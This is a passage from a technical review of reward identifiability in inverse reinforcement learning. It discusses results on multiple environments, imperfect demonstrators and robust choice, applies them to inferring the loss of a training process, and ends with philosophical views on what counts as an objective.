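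In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) add a known reward for each task to the person's unknown reward. The known reward has fixed units, which fixes the scale of the unknown reward and leaves only an additive constant ambiguous. An observer who chooses the tasks can raise or lower the known reward for a state until the person's choice changes. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy and doesn't depend on the number of states.

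They also consider an assistant that can't choose its tasks and receives a demonstration whenever it makes a serious mistake. With d unknown reward values and a tolerance of ε, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes. The assistant may still never identify the reward. If the same task comes up every day, for example, it can perform well by copying the first demonstration, without learning anything more about the reward.

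Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to identify the reward of agents that err. Suppose two entropy-regularized agents have the same reward, which depends only on the state and action, but different discount factors or transition probabilities. With n states and k actions, each agent's policy leaves n unknown values v(s). The formula for the reward must give the same result for both agents, so there are nk equations in 2n unknowns. If the environments differ in the right way, these equations determine the reward up to a constant.

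Observing the agent at a second discount factor can settle whether the agent in the example with states A and B likes being in B or only likes getting there. The first reward gives 1 for each step begun in B, and the shaped version gives 9 for moving to B and −9 for leaving. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent heads for B 71 per cent of the time under either reward. If γ falls to 0.5, heading for B is worth 0.5 more than heading for A under the first reward, so the agent does so 62 per cent of the time. Under the shaped reward, an agent in A gains 9 by moving to B now but gives up the chance to earn the same 9 one step later, which is worth 4.5 after discounting. The remaining advantage of 4.5 makes it head for B 99 per cent of the time.

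Changing the floor would not have helped, because potential shaping cancels out under any transition probabilities. Different transitions help in Cao and colleagues' theorem because the theorem is restricted to rewards that do not depend on the next state. Without that restriction, an observer has to vary the discount factor to detect shaping.

Rolland and colleagues turn the condition on the two environments into a test an observer can carry out. For each action, they place the two environments' matrices I − γT side by side, where γ is the discount factor and T contains the action's transition probabilities, and then stack the results for all actions. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. If the environments differ only in their discount factor, the condition is that the differences between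 the actions' transition matrices, when stacked, have rank n − 1. The two-state example passes this test.

Passing this test doesn't guarantee a good estimate. If the discount factor had fallen only from 0.9 to 0.89, the agent would have headed for B 71 per cent of the time under the first reward and 73 per cent under the second. The observer would need about 2,000 choices to tell these apart reliably. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the difference between two environments' transition probabilities by a *principal angle*, which generalizes the angle between two planes. It proves that a larger angle gives a better guarantee that the recovered reward will transfer to a new environment.

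In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose from a fixed list of environments. Their algorithm tries each environment in turn until its estimate is reliable, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. After n rounds, an agent trained on the inferred reward falls short of the best policy by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n in every listed environment, however long the list is. In experiments, the method needed as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as competing methods. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how randomly the expert acts.

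### Demonstrators with known limits

Several imperfect demonstrators in one environment can also narrow down the reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use a declared limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return, and they assume no formula for the demonstrators' errors. The observer rules out any reward under which a demonstrator would fall short by more than their limit, and keeps the rewards that satisfy every limit.

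Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge this set. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time on actions that nobody has tried before and has a low enough limit. Kim and colleagues also bound how badly an optimal demonstrator could perform under any reward that remains. The bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. It can also be small when all of them are poor, provided that their behaviour is varied and their limits are tight. For example, if a demonstrator is known to fall short by at most 0.2 and actually falls short by 0.2, any reward under which they fall short by even slightly more is ruled out.

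Much depends on the declared limits, which can't be inferred from the behaviour. A constant reward also satisfies every limit. Kim and colleagues therefore recover the set of rewards that would remain possible if the demonstrator were optimal, and need further assumptions to choose one of them.

### What more environments leave open

Some features of the world, such as the weather, change in ways that the agent can't influence. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes such a variable, the reward can't be identified, even up to a constant, from observing any number of experts. A commuter who enjoys rain and one who hates it may make all the same choices, because neither can change the weather. Similarly, in training, any part of the loss that varies between batches of data but doesn't depend on the parameters changes the reported loss without affecting the updates.

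An agent's reward can also stay ambiguous because another agent's behavior never changes. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader, such as a ranger planning patrols, and a follower, such as a poacher who responds to them. They prove that if the ranger never changes the patrol, even unlimited data may not reveal enough about the poacher's reward to plan a good patrol. Varying the patrols to provoke informative responses solves the problem in their setting. Someone observing two networks in training may likewise learn little about one network's loss while the other stays fixed.

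Observing the agent in more environments cannot identify its behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because a model that outputs the observed policy for each environment fits any reward. The results above avoid this problem by assuming either that the agent follows one known rule in every environment or that the observer knows a limit on the agent's errors. If the assumed rule is slightly wrong, more data won't correct it. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantee then includes an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is.

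### New environments for a training process

For a training process, the environment is the step that turns a computed update into new parameters. An experimenter can change it, for example, by applying only a fraction of each update or by freezing some parameters. Starting the run from different parameters changes the state but not the environment. Replacing the optimizer changes the behavioural model, and new training data usually changes the loss.

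In the example θ′ = 0.9θ, applying half of each update, so that θ′ = θ + u/2, distinguished gradient descent from the planner with γ = 0.5. More patient planners respond differently, as the following derivation, original to this report, shows. Let the planner pay qθ² + u² at each step, with the q that explains the original updates (0.011 if γ = 1 and 0.122 if γ = 0.5). Let pθ² be the lowest total cost from θ, and write the best update as u = −kθ. Minimizing the cost gives

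k = γp/(2 + γp/2) and p = q + k² + γp(1 − k/2)²

The solution is p = 0.216 and k = 0.103 with γ = 1, and p = 0.238 and k = 0.058 with γ = 0.5. The table gives these updates, the results for one other planner, and the results when the experimenter applies only a quarter of each update.

| Process | Whole update applied | Half applied | Quarter applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, γ = 1 | −0.1θ | −0.103θ | −0.104θ |
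| Planner, γ = 0.994 | −0.1θ | −0.100θ | −0.096θ |
| Planner, γ = 0.5 | −0.1θ | −0.058θ | −0.030θ |
| Plain gradient descent | −0.1θ | −0.1θ | −0.1θ |

Halving the effect of each update means it takes more effort to move the parameter a given distance, but it also keeps the parameter away from zero for longer. The most patient planner gives full weight to the future penalty for being away from zero and makes slightly larger updates. The impatient planner gives that penalty little weight and saves effort instead. The discount factor couldn't be identified from the original updates, but within this family each discount factor produces a different response to the halving.

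One planner, with γ of about 0.994, responds to having only half of each update applied exactly as gradient descent does, so this experiment alone can't rule out planning. Applying a quarter of each update rules out that planner. The reward −(u + 0.1θ)², which only restates the update rule, is consistent with both experiments.

If the process trains a reinforcement learner, the experimenter can also change the learner's environment or its discount factor. Changing the discount factor can reveal shaping, because shaping leaves the policy gradient unchanged only while the learner uses the discount factor with which the shaping was constructed. For the policy gradient learner that starts in A and moves to B with probability p at every step, the slope of the expected return in p was 9 at γ = 0.9, both for the reward for being in B and for its shaped version. If the experimenter sets γ to 0.5,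 the slope falls to 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 for the first reward and remains 9 for the second. The experimenter can therefore tell the two rewards apart by whether the updates shrink to a ninth of their size or stay the same, without knowing the learning rate, so long as it is constant.

An experimenter with access to the training code can also add a known loss to the unknown one, as Amin, Jiang and Singh do with rewards. Suppose they add θ²/2 and the process then follows the sum, with each optimizer's learning rates unchanged. At θ = 1, all four candidates in the earlier table gave an update of −0.1. The new updates are −0.2 for θ²/2, −0.15 for θ², zero for −θ²/2, and about −0.117 for θ² + θ⁴. With this one addition, the experimenter can determine the scale and sign of the loss and distinguish the two shapes.

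But this relies on knowing that the optimizer follows the sum and adds nothing to it. One can move any term D from the loss to the optimizer by defining a new optimizer that first adds D to its input. Experiments with added losses can't detect this change, so they can't distinguish an L2 penalty in the loss from the equivalent weight decay in the optimizer.

### Choosing well without knowing the objective

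An observer may have to act even when no further experiment is possible. Skalse and Abate's test gives only a yes or no, so it rejects even an ambiguity that would do almost no harm. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the harm instead. For each possible choice, they find the remaining candidate reward under which it would turn out worst, and they recommend the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. They call the harm in that outcome the *uninformativeness* of the data for the purpose. If it is too large, the observer should collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

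Suppose an engineer knows that a loss is either θ²/2 or θ² and wants to get as close to zero as possible in one step of gradient descent from θ = 1. The best learning rate is 1 for the first loss and 0.5 for the second. The step ends at a distance of 1 from zero if the engineer uses a rate of 1 and the loss is θ², and at a distance of 0.5 if the engineer uses a rate of 0.5 and the loss is θ²/2. A rate of 2/3 ends at a distance of 1/3 for either loss. No other rate guarantees a smaller distance, so the uninformativeness is 1/3.

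A rate of 2/3 is ideal for the loss ¾θ², which the engineer knows is not the true loss. Lazzati and Metelli note that, similarly, the safest reward to report may be one that the data have ruled out. Work on reward learning has concentrated on finding a reward that fits the data.

This approach can be very cautious, because one far-fetched candidate may determine the choice. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) instead averages the compatible rewards and uses the result to generalize the agent's behaviour. It derives simple formulas for the average under the three standard behavioural models. But an average requires a weight for every candidate, and the behaviour doesn't determine them.

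### Whether one candidate is the real objective

If several losses remain after an observer has done every available experiment, one view is that the objective is the whole class of them. Amin, Jiang and Singh take this view of rewards, because knowing the class is enough to generalize perfectly to new tasks. Nobody then has to choose between candidates that make the same predictions. But the class depends on which experiments count. For θ′ = 0.9θ, the loss θ² + θ⁴ is in the class if the observer can only watch the process, but not if the observer can switch it to Newton's method. Counting every possible experiment doesn't help, because if the optimizer could be anything, every loss stays in the class.

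Another view is that the objective is the function that causes the updates, meaning the one the process evaluates or differentiates to compute them. This view is the most useful for someone who intends to edit the process, because they can use it to work out which terms will disappear if they replace the loss. The main objection is that it makes the objective depend on details of the program that have no effect on the trained model. For example, a compiler that replaced a loss and its derivative with one line of arithmetic would remove the objective without changing any update. The "loss" in policy gradient code would also count as the objective, although it doesn't measure performance. One could answer that the real cause is the expected return, since the programmer chose the loss formula to estimate the return's gradient, but this relies on the programmer's reasons, which need not appear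 in either the updates or the code.

On a third view, an objective is a convenient description, as goals are in Dennett's intentional stance, and there is no further fact about which description is correct. This explains why no measurement settles whether GRPO's division by the standard deviation belongs to the objective or the optimizer, since the choice would be like a choice of coordinates. But some convenient descriptions turn out to be false. The planning model of θ′ = 0.9θ fitted every update until the experimenter applied only part of each one, and when two players with opposite losses circle, no loss falls throughout the motion.

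Even if these are facts about updates, describing them in terms of an objective helps predict what the process will do. The description "plain descent on θ²/2" correctly predicts how such a process will respond when someone adds a new loss, while "multiply θ by 0.9" does not. This is good evidence that the process has a part that responds to losses and that an experimenter can change that part's input, but it isn't evidence about terms that could be counted as part of either the loss or the optimizer. For those terms, the view that the objective is only a convenient description seems right.
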